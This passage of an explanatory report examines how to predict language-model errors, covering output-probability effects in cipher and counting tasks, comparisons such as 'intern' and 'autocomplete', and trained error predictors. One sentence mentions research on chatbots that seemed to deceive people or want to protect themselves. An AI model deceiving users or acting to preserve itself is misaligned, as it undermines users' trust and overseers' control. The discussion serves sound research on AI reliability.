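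People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The effect could plausibly appear in this group, since they would have fewer expectations specific to AI. I would not rely on this result, though, because the comparison was exploratory and its published standard error seems too small. The comparison used only a fraction of a third of the participants, yet its standard error ($0.02) is hardly larger than the one for the whole sample. The analysis may have treated each person's eight bids as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

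### When an odd mistake is good evidence

Any mistake is some evidence against a system. An odd mistake is stronger evidence than an ordinary one only if odd mistakes make up a larger share of bad systems' mistakes than of good systems' mistakes.

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good, with 10% of its answers useless, or poor, with 40% useless. If the same share of useless answers is odd in both cases, any useless answer lowers the chance that the chatbot is good to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 20%. Now suppose that only 5% of a good chatbot's useless answers are odd, compared with 40% of a poor one's. The probability that an answer is both useless and odd is then 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 for a good chatbot and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for a poor one, so an odd useless answer lowers the chance that the chatbot is good to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.16), or about 3%.

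| Share of mistakes that are odd | Chance that the chatbot is good after an understandable mistake | Chance that it is good after an odd mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same for good and poor chatbots | 20% | 20% |
| 5% for good, 40% for poor | 28% | 3% |

The second row describes human advisers fairly well. A competent shop assistant may misremember which car seat is safest but will almost never start talking about baby food, so a customer who hears this is right to leave. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that Dewey fits the first row better. Dewey always displays its closest match, so its answers look strange to people where its measure of similarity differs from ours. Nobody has compared many parenting chatbots to see whether the ones that make odd mistakes also make more mistakes, so a cautious parent couldn't have known which row applied.

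Dreyfuss and Raux point out that giving up projection would also have drawbacks. An observer who ignored human features and learned about each task separately would avoid the wrong inferences but might learn more slowly and put off using a helpful system. But projection does more harm when a system's errors are less like a person's.

Users with more evidence can judge a system on the tasks they need it for, instead of raising or lowering their trust in all of it. If a tool fails the five simplest diagrams, someone who needs simple flow charts should drop it, but someone who needs complicated ones should keep it, even though the pattern is strange. A few odd mistakes in a long record of good answers are a poor reason to stop using a system. A known error rate, like the one in the diagram study, is better evidence of overall quality than how silly one failure looks.

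How much people lose by giving up a tool also depends on the alternative. Parents who turned Dewey down got a large collection of good articles, so most of them probably lost little. Someone whose only other option is to guess loses more.

One advantage of odd mistakes is that people notice them. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food loses a few seconds. But the more reasonable reply to the question about chicken salad begins "Absolutely" and then praises leafy greens, so a hurried reader could take it as a yes to the chicken.

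## Predicting errors from what the model was trained on

Anyone who knows that Dewey displays the answer to the most similar stored question can predict its odd mistakes. This is a mechanistic prediction, which means predicting a system's errors from how its developers built and trained it. Nobody can follow a language model's billions of parameters as they can Dewey's matching, but the training that set those parameters is fairly easy to describe.

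*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) borrows its method from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and find them months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried food. A biologist who knows this can guess that nutcrackers have the better spatial memory, and tests confirm it. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text ("autoregression" in the title), and McCoy and colleagues used this fact to make specific predictions about how the models would behave when people use them for other tasks.

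### How a common answer can beat the right one

Next-word prediction teaches a model many skills. Predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" requires some arithmetic, for example. It also teaches the model which words and sentences are common, and Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the input. The second is the output probability, which is how likely a piece of text is to occur, based on the model's training data. If a task has only one right answer, the first term should be zero for every other answer, and output probability shouldn't matter. But a model estimates the first term imperfectly, so it stays slightly above zero for some wrong answers, and a very common wrong answer can then become more probable than the right one.

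Suppose a model has to decode a message that ends with "a bridge of their owl". Its reading of the coded letters favours "owl" over "own" by 5 to 1, but in ordinary text "own" is 100 times as likely as "owl" after those words. The combined odds are 100 / 5, or 20 to 1, for "own", so the model wrongly answers "own". If the message had ended with "own", the same weak reading of the letters would have been enough to get the right answer.

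The table extends this example, assuming that only two answers are possible.

| How strongly the input favours the right answer | Probability of the right answer if it is 100 times rarer than the wrong one | If both are equally common | If it is 100 times more common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 1 | 5% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 91% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem that models are trained to solve. They expect a model that has become good at this problem to behave roughly as the formula implies, but they don't claim that it carries out the calculation.

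They draw three predictions from it. Models should make more errors when the right output is improbable, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They should make more errors on rare tasks, because a model that has seen few examples of a task judges the fit between input and output less accurately (the top row of the table). Improbable inputs should cause errors for a similar reason, but less often, since models can usually apply what they have learned to new inputs. The exception is a task that requires remembering something about the particular input, such as giving a public figure's birthday from their name.

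### Pairs of tasks that look equally hard

The researchers tested these predictions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, the leading models of 2023 and early 2024. The models answered without working through steps first. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, covers only the two GPT models but gives more exact figures.

Several experiments compare a common version of a task with a rare one that requires the same operations. One such task is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the usual textbook example. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, but shifts other than these three are rare.

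| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Form a word from a list of words | Join the first letters | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
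| Encode in a play language | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | The same rule with the ending "-uv" | 13% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages contain examples of it. To check whether the rare formula was harder only because its answers were less familiar numbers, the researchers repeated the test with inputs chosen so that both formulas gave the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and still scored 0% on the rare one.

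The two versions of each task are about equally hard for a person. Someone who can shift letters back by three can shift them back by two, probably a little faster, and multiplying by 7/5 takes the same steps as multiplying by 9/5. Human difficulty therefore predicts no gap, or for the ciphers a small one in the opposite direction from the model's. This is a judgment about the tasks, because McCoy and colleagues did not test people. Some pairs are less even: most people have never sorted a list backwards or joined second letters, and would probably make a few more mistakes, but a drop from 76% to 3% seems very unlikely.

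McCoy and colleagues estimated how common different sorting tasks are by counting mentions in C4, a large public collection of web pages. Alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order came up only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. The theory therefore predicts similar accuracy on the two number-sorting tasks, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending.

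The frequency counts don't fully explain which shifts the models decode well. GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, though it was noticeably better at 13, as were most of the other models. McCoy and colleagues take its success on rare shifts as a sign that it had learned a more general method.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

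To vary output probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service and replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these sentences to make an even less probable set. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on which set the answer came from.

| Task | Accuracy when the answer is an ordinary sentence | Accuracy when the answer is a shuffled sentence |
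| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

A person reversing a list of words follows the same steps whether or not the result makes sense. A sensible result helps a little, because the person can see that the words are coming out right, and psychologists have found that people process probable sentences more easily. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than models, but say that only a matched experiment with people could establish this.

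The theory also predicts which wrong answer a model will give. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely word, then encoded the result. When decoding it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the right one. For example, they changed names that "were chanted" to names that "were changed", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" to a plan to collaborate with "others".

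When a model has hardly learned a cipher, it gets almost no information from the coded text, so its output depends on which text is most probable. When GPT-4 decoded a shift of 10, it turned a sentence about a university professor into the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Output probability can't explain every error, though. GPT-4 also decoded "This decision was influenced" as "This decryption was engineered", even though "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The model seems to have picked up the subject of ciphers from its instructions.

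### Counting letters and counting items

How a model receives text can also help predict its errors. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. The model receives a number for each token, not the letters in it. This suggests that it will have trouble with questions such as how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", which a child who can spell can answer.

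Models make these mistakes, but tokenization explains them less well than one would expect. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words in a test by McCoy and colleagues, so it had learned which letters its tokens contain.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven non-reasoning models on four kinds of question about the letters in short strings. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. GPT-4o scored 89% and 63% on these two tasks. Counting was the easiest of the four kinds, although people usually cite a counting question, how many r's are in "strawberry", as the extreme case.

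Models made more counting errors when words were longer and when the letter being counted occurred more often, while the number of tokens in the word had almost no effect. People also find it harder to count letters in long words. Tokens had more effect when models had to find a letter's position. Accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, but the correlation was modest, about −0.23 for finding a letter's first occurrence.

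Very small models hardly count letters at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1". That is the right count for most letters in most words, so we would expect it to be a probable output when the input has little influence.

Models make similar errors when they count lists of whole words. In the tests by McCoy and colleagues, models counted a list more accurately when its length was a common number. GPT-4, for example, often did better on multiples of ten than on the numbers next to them, whereas a person would find a list of 30 words slightly harder to count than a list of 29. A number's frequency in web text predicted GPT-4's accuracy better than the number's size did (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70).

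*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Every model counted items made of random characters more accurately than common words, even though the random items took about four times as many tokens. One version of Qwen counted every list of ten correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven. Its wrong answers for odd lengths were often a nearby even number, while Llama models usually answered too low.

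Even when a model's answer was wrong, Ait Hou and colleagues could read the right count from its activations with a linear probe in 85% to 96% of cases. This fits the idea that information from the input is present but is overridden when the model produces its answer. But the researchers couldn't trace the wrong numbers to the training data. For OLMo, whose training data is public, neither the frequency of numbers in a sample of 50,000 documents nor the replies used in its later training explained why it favours certain numbers. Frequency can therefore suggest that a model will favour some numbers without showing which ones.

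### What changed when models began to reason

The models in these tables are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current systems fail. In their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. They ran only some of the original tasks because o1 was expensive to use.

With o1, most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. It scored 100% at joining the first letters of words and 99.9% at joining the second letters. Because high scores can hide a remaining difference, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did worse on 12 when the answer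 was an unlikely sentence.

The hypothetical odds in the first table show why the difference appears only when the right answer is rare. If the right answer is the common one, the probability of getting it right is close to 100% whether the evidence is weak or strong. If the right answer is rare, the probability is 5% with weak evidence and 91% with strong evidence.

Output probability still had a large effect on o1. Its accuracy on ciphers was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. o1 made far fewer errors, but they were more concentrated on improbable answers. Its error rate was more than six times as high on the least probable sentences as on the most probable, while GPT-4's was less than twice as high.

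o1 also generated longer hidden reasoning for improbable answers and for rare versions of the cipher and letter-joining tasks, even when its accuracy was the same. An unusual request to a reasoning model may therefore result in a longer wait instead of a wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect survives. A model produces its reasoning one word at a time, so common text can displace correct text at any step. It may also tend to produce reasoning that leads to a plausible answer. An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) looks like the first problem. GPT-4o correctly explained how to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the model replaced the meaningless string "rakibo" with the English word "ranker".

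Later evidence is thinner. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own instructions for a task. On ciphers, these instructions helped most with uncommon shifts. They also improved the results of weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at low effort, so those models had still been making errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lists counting letters among the simple problems on which the most advanced models of mid-2025 still made errors. Published results for the full set of paired tasks seem to stop at o1, so it is unclear how much of the pattern remains in the leading models of late 2026.

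Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure the probabilities a model assigns before it has any evidence, in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave small Gemma and Llama models random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. Every shift was equally likely, but each model consistently chose some shifts more often than others, and these differed between models. Knowing which ciphers are popular online may therefore not be enough to predict a particular model's errors.

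The prediction changes when a model can use tools. A short program shifts letters by 12 as reliably as by 13, and McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could run code, although they did not test this systematically. Uzan and Pinter say that models count letters better if they spell the word out first or run a program. Errors should then have other causes, such as the model not using the tool or not detecting that its program has misread the input, as happened with the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested on pictures.

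### Why a model's abilities are uneven

How often a task appears in training text is one explanation for why models' abilities are uneven. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue more broadly that models improve quickly where developers have plenty of training data and good measures of success, and slowly where they lack them. Text records what people concluded but seldom how they noticed a mistake or decided to start again. Developers also optimise their models for published benchmarks, and Mineault and colleagues found that the benchmarks in three recent launches rarely test such abilities.

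Their example is an app for practising chess endgames. Leading models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of working code to display a board with movable pieces, but couldn't reliably set up legal positions on it. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces movable but would at least check that the positions made sense.

Mineault and colleagues also compare how success declines for models and people as tasks get longer. If every step of a task carries the same risk of failure, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Models up to GPT-3.5 fit this pattern. From GPT-4 onwards the ratio is about a fifth, and for people it is about a twenty-fifth. So a person who completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete about half of 25-hour tasks, while a recent model with the same success rate on one-hour tasks would complete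 about half of five-hour tasks. Mineault and colleagues think that people do better because they notice and correct their own errors.

This account is useful because it implies that users should expect trouble with work that requires self-checking, but it is still a hypothesis. Part of the evidence for it is that large brain-imaging datasets cover vision and language, where AI does well, and neglect the abilities where it does badly. Those datasets didn't make models good at language, so the match doesn't show that missing data causes the weaknesses.

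*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited amount of adjustment to the model's parameters. It proves that concentrating this adjustment on some abilities leads to uneven gains, and that improving one ability takes away from others unless the abilities share enough structure. These results are about a mathematical model and don't identify which abilities will lose out in a real system.

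Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, ran a small experiment in which the right answers were known exactly. He trained tiny networks on boards with five slots of numbers, where predicting the next board required the total of only one slot. After training, a probe could recover that total 97% to 98% of the time, and the other four totals only 5% to 10% of the time. The networks' average error was very low, but they failed on some specially constructed sequences. They had learned what their training required and little else, as the mechanistic approach assumes. However, Tsiokos notes that nobody has tested whether larger systems behave the same way.

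### What a user can do with it

Mechanistic predictions and predictions from human difficulty often agree, because people also struggle with things they rarely meet. Zhou and colleagues based the difficulty score for a city question on how little known the city was. Little-known cities also appear less often in training text, so both approaches predict lower accuracy on those questions. Separating the two approaches requires pairs such as the two formulas, where the frequency changes but the steps stay the same.

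On those pairs, the mechanistic approach did much better with 2023 models. But McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that would put models in improbable situations, since they needed errors to study. The results show that models find some tasks harder than others, but not how often people will run into the problem when drafting letters or summarising reports, since few people need to decode a shift of 12.

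Users can't see the training data. Even the researchers had to estimate its contents from public collections such as C4, and those estimates wrongly predicted the order of GPT-4's accuracy on its three best ciphers. Users can still make rough comparisons, such as guessing that web pages contain more examples of converting Celsius to Fahrenheit than of multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

Output probability seems harder to use, because someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer. But they often know whether the right answer might look strange, as when they want an exact copy of a poem with odd spellings, a summary of a contract with an unusual clause, or the solution to a famous riddle with one detail changed. In each case, the model's likely error is to give the usual version instead.

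These errors are also harder to spot than Dewey's odd answers. The sentence "their names were changed for security reasons" makes more sense than the correct one, so a reader has no reason to suspect it and will find the mistake only by comparing it with the original.

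## Intern, autocomplete or alien mind: which comparison predicts errors best

Few users will estimate how often a cipher or formula appears on the web. Most rely on a comparison they have heard, such as the idea that a chatbot is like an intern or a powerful autocomplete. Comparisons are easy to remember, and people can apply them to tasks nobody has tested. But the popular ones began as advice or warnings, not as ways to predict which answers would be wrong.

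### Where the comparisons come from

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the phrase "jagged technological frontier", recommends in his newsletter and his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) that people treat a chatbot like an intern who is fast and eager to please but sometimes makes things up. This is mainly advice to manage the chatbot by explaining the job, giving some background and checking the work.

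"Stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The paper is about the problems with building ever larger language models, such as the energy they use and the prejudices in their training text. The phrase describes a program that strings words together according to how they combine in that text, without reference to their meaning. It is a warning against mistaking fluent writing for understanding. People who call a chatbot "autocomplete" are making much the same point.

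In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare a chatbot to an actor improvising a character that fits the conversation so far. This comparison lets people say that a chatbot "lied" without assuming a human mind behind the words. They used it to explain conversations in which a chatbot seemed to deceive someone or to want to protect itself.

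The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, whom Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, wrote of language models in 2023 that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to us, and asked what kind of intelligence this could be if it wasn't human. Mitchell points out that psychologists already study "alien intelligences", namely babies and animals, and spend years learning to design experiments that rule out misleading explanations. She also describes the view that a language model is a technology like the library or the printing press, which gives people access to what others have written, rather than an individual mind.

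Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that people tend to make two wrong comparisons. They first expect a chatbot to behave like ordinary software, which either works or doesn't. When it works only some of the time, they compare it to a coworker and are surprised again. A coworker who can write a poem in Spanish can also write one of exactly 25 words, but Saßmannshausen and Wagener say language models are good at the first task and bad at the second. They give this example without measurements, and it may not hold for current reasoning models.

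### Five tasks

None of these authors made forecasts for particular tasks, so the ones in the table are my own reading of the two most specific comparisons. The model in these forecasts has no calculator and can't run code.

| Task | Intern | Autocomplete | What tests found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add two 30-digit numbers | Usually right, with more slips when there are more carries | Wrong, because the sum isn't in any text | Accuracy fell as carries increased, but models of 2023 also got some easy sums wrong |
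| Count a letter in a word | Right | A common small number | Seven non-reasoning models were right 77% of the time on average |
| Decode a cipher with a rare shift | Slow but right, as with a common shift | Wrong, often with a common sentence as the answer | GPT-4 scored 76% on a shift of 3 and 2% on a shift of 2, but o1 closed most of such gaps |
| Solve a word problem with an irrelevant detail | Ignores the detail if the problem is simple | Uses the detail, because textbook problems usually need every number | Accuracy on graduate economics problems fell by 12 percentage points |
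| Summarise a contract with an unusual clause | Notices the clause or asks about it, but may misjudge its legal effect | Describes the usual clause instead | No single right answer, so no simple accuracy figure |

The first three results come from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, from Uzan and Pinter, and from McCoy and colleagues.

The intern comparison predicts errors well on the long sum, where human difficulty is a reasonable guide. It fails on letters and ciphers because an intern who can do a task once can do a slightly different version of it, and a model may not be able to. It may also mislead people about the contract. A manager would expect an intern to come back with a question, but Saßmannshausen and Wagener report that models often settle on an assumption early in a conversation and don't correct it later.

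The "autocomplete" comparison is better at identifying where models are weak, and for ciphers it also predicts what the wrong answer will look like, but it predicts far too many failures. A model that could only repeat its training text would fail almost every question in an unpublished exam, yet the 38 models that took the economics exam got 59% of the ordinary questions right. McCoy and colleagues claim, more modestly, that common text influences the answer most when the model has little other evidence. Someone who has only heard the word "autocomplete" won't know this and is unlikely to ask whether a cipher shift of 12 is rarer than a shift of 13.

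The role-play comparison makes a similar forecast for all five tasks. It predicts that the model will produce the kind of answer the character would give, such as an exact number from a mathematician or a tidy summary from a lawyer, whether or not the content is right. This describes well how newer models replaced non-answers with confident wrong answers, but it doesn't help a user tell a right sum from a wrong one.

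### Whether it is better to have no picture at all

The alien comparison makes no forecast for any of the tasks, which can be an advantage. Suppose half of a user's tasks are easy for people and half are hard. One forecaster thinks of the model as an intern and expects it to pass 95% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Another thinks of it as an alien and gives every task a 50% chance of success. A third knows only the model's overall success rate and uses that rate as the forecast for every task.

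The table gives their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

| Forecaster | If the model really passes 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones | If the model passes 80% of both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intern | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Alien | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overall success rate | 0.22 | 0.16 |

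When a model's errors follow human difficulty, the intern comparison predicts them better than the model's overall success rate does. Otherwise, it predicts them no better than a coin flip. The models tested so far fall between these two cases, and the best predictions come from knowing both a model's success rate and how strongly its errors follow human difficulty.

### An economics exam with irrelevant passages

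*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tests the fourth task in the list on 38 models, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems on topics such as monopoly pricing and the choice between work and leisure. Each problem has one right answer, and none appears in a public benchmark. Each also has a second version with an extra passage, usually about 37 words long, that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. Each model answered both versions five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one. Another language model marked the answers, and a second marker agreed with it 97.6% of the time on a sample.

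The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the extra passage. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

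A manager can often tell that an intern is confused from gaps in the explanation, but here the explanations gave little sign of errors. The reasoning was wrong more often when there was an extra passage, yet the answers followed from it about as often. Of the answers for which Akimitsu requested an explanation, 85% followed from the reasoning shown with the passage and 86% without it.

The experiment can't show that people lack this weakness, because no people took the exam. Graduate students also learn from textbook problems in which nearly every detail matters, so the extra passage would probably mislead some of them too. The kiwi problem from the Apple test is better evidence of an error people wouldn't usually make, since few adults would subtract the small kiwis.

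Akimitsu also asked each model to rate the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. If the ratings predicted a model's errors, users could ask it which answers to doubt. But the correlation between the ratings and accuracy was only −0.185, where −1 would mean that higher ratings perfectly predicted lower accuracy and 0 would mean no relation.

| Problems, by the model's own rating | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Share of right answers lost |
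| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest quarter | 67% | 49% | 26% |
| Second quarter | 68% | 53% | 21% |
| Third quarter | 59% | 49% | 17% |
| Hardest quarter | 38% | 32% | 16% |

The ratings identify the hardest problems, but accuracy is the same in the two easiest quarters, where a third of the answers are wrong. Akimitsu emphasises that the passage lowers accuracy most on the problems that models rate as easy, which a human reviewer is also least likely to check. This is partly because 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter never produced a right answer even without the passage, so the passage couldn't make them worse. When such pairs are excluded, the pattern is weaker and only marginally significant.

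Models also rated the problems as slightly easier when the passage was included, by 0.18 points out of 10. The phrase "more confident" in the title refers to this difference, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### What a metaphor changes

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and collected about 11,800 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The largest groups compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant or employee (8%) and a robot (8%). Neither an alien nor a parrot is among the 20, although one participant described a computer that predicts the next word without understanding it.

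Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as a person rose by 34%, as more people named a teacher, a friend or an assistant and fewer named a computer or a search engine. The metaphors also became warmer, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. ChatGPT and its rivals improved a great deal in those months, so the changes in people's metaphors didn't simply reflect changes in the systems' abilities.

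In one survey, people's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the differences in how much they trusted it. Adding their metaphors for AI, and how humanlike, warm and competent these were, raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. The survey can't show whether people's metaphors affected their trust or their trust affected their choice of metaphor.

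In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 260 people use a chat assistant operated by a hidden person, and changed only the metaphor that introduced it. People liked the assistant better, and were more willing to keep using it, when the metaphor had led them to expect less competence. In a later part of the study, however, metaphors that suggested competence made people more eager to try an assistant, so describing an assistant as competent may attract users but then disappoint them.

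Neither study asked people to predict errors, and a metaphor can raise trust without helping people judge when to trust. Dreyfuss and Raux did have people forecast a system's answers. They compared a humanlike presentation with a "black box" one and concluded that making AI seem human can backfire by strengthening projection. This is evidence against the intern comparison, at least for tasks where human difficulty is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that "autocomplete" would do better. To test that, researchers would have to give one group the intern comparison, another the autocomplete comparison and a third no comparison, then have all three forecast the same model's answers to the same questions. I expect the differences would be small, since people who hear "intern" can still disagree about what an intern gets wrong.

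### Records of past errors

A forecaster can also skip these comparisons and count how often a model has been right. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three language models forecast whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The forecasters got each question, a short description of each of the six models without its name, and the results after every 25 questions. Their forecasts were right 79% of the time, or 82% when they also placed bets with pretend money.

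Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always forecasting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, who had no results at the start. By the last 25 questions, those who placed bets had reached 87%. This was a small pilot by one researcher, and the forecasters weren't people, but it shows how hard it can be to predict a system's performance as well from a description of it as from a short record of its results.

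This kind of record helps a user choose between models, but not decide which questions not to ask the model they chose, because it gives every question the same forecast.

### Predictors trained on past errors

To forecast how a model will do on individual questions, researchers train a separate program on its past results. As an example, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems. One never misses a pedestrian by day but often does at night. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but at random. The first is safer because a person can take over at night.

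Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the idea on 41 language models. Their predictors turned each question's text into a list of numbers, then learned which kinds of question a model had got wrong. Four ways of producing the numbers and three learning methods for each model gave 492 combinations. Most performed close to guessing, and the best reached an AUC (a ranking score on which guessing gives 0.5) of about 0.7. The predictors did worse on questions from a different benchmark. People may not do much better than these predictors. The researchers cite an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people only just beat random guessing at forecasting GPT-4's answers.

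The second approach describes what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales, known as ADeLe, that run from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is ("atypicality") and how much work it contains ("volume"). A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

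This extends the ability model described at the start by giving each language model 18 ability levels, one per scale, instead of a single level. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is predicted to fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Including atypicality adds part of the mechanistic approach, because training data contains fewer examples of unusual questions.

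Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success from these levels and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. Across 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate, the program's average AUC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Its probabilities were off by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks.

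The next table shows what each AUC would mean for a model that gets 75 of 100 questions right. The user sends it only the 80 questions that the model is forecast as most likely to get right. The calculation assumes that the forecasts for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width.

| Predictor | AUC | Errors among the 20 questions held back (of 25) | Error rate on the 80 questions sent |
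| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 5 | 25% |
| Best predictors in PredictaBoard | about 0.70 | 9 | 20% |
| Demand scales, new benchmarks | 0.75 | 11 | 18% |
| Demand scales, new tasks | 0.81 | 12 | 16% |
| Demand scales, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 13 | 15% |
| Perfect predictor | 1.00 | 20 | 6% |

Using the demand scales to hold back a fifth of the questions would therefore catch about half the errors. That is an improvement, but about one in six of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues found the same limit when they measured how many questions a predictor could let through while keeping errors below a fixed rate. The best combinations did well when one answer in five could be wrong, but they let through a much smaller share of questions when the limit was one in ten.

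Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the questions they used. On the ADeLe questions, a text-only predictor much like those in PredictaBoard had an average AUC of 0.81. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested their predictors on one benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, while the ADeLe set mixes 20 benchmarks, some with very low demands. Questions are easier to rank when they differ a lot. The advantage of the scales appeared on new tasks, where the text-only predictor's AUC fell to 0.74.

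*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the version published in *Nature*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This looks like a misreading of the AUC, which the 2025 version gives as 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama on familiar tasks. The AUC is different from the share of forecasts that are correct. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always forecasting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5.

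On new benchmarks, the AUC of predictions for reasoning models fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models to get wrong. The shortage is likely to be worse for the models of late 2026, which are much stronger than o1.

The scales could eventually make human and model errors directly comparable. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) rates the demands of questions that people have already answered, then estimates what share of people worldwide would get each one right. Most test-takers aren't typical of the world's population, so a language model adjusts the results for differences such as age. The new scale's measure of human difficulty is therefore partly a language model's estimate of how people would do.

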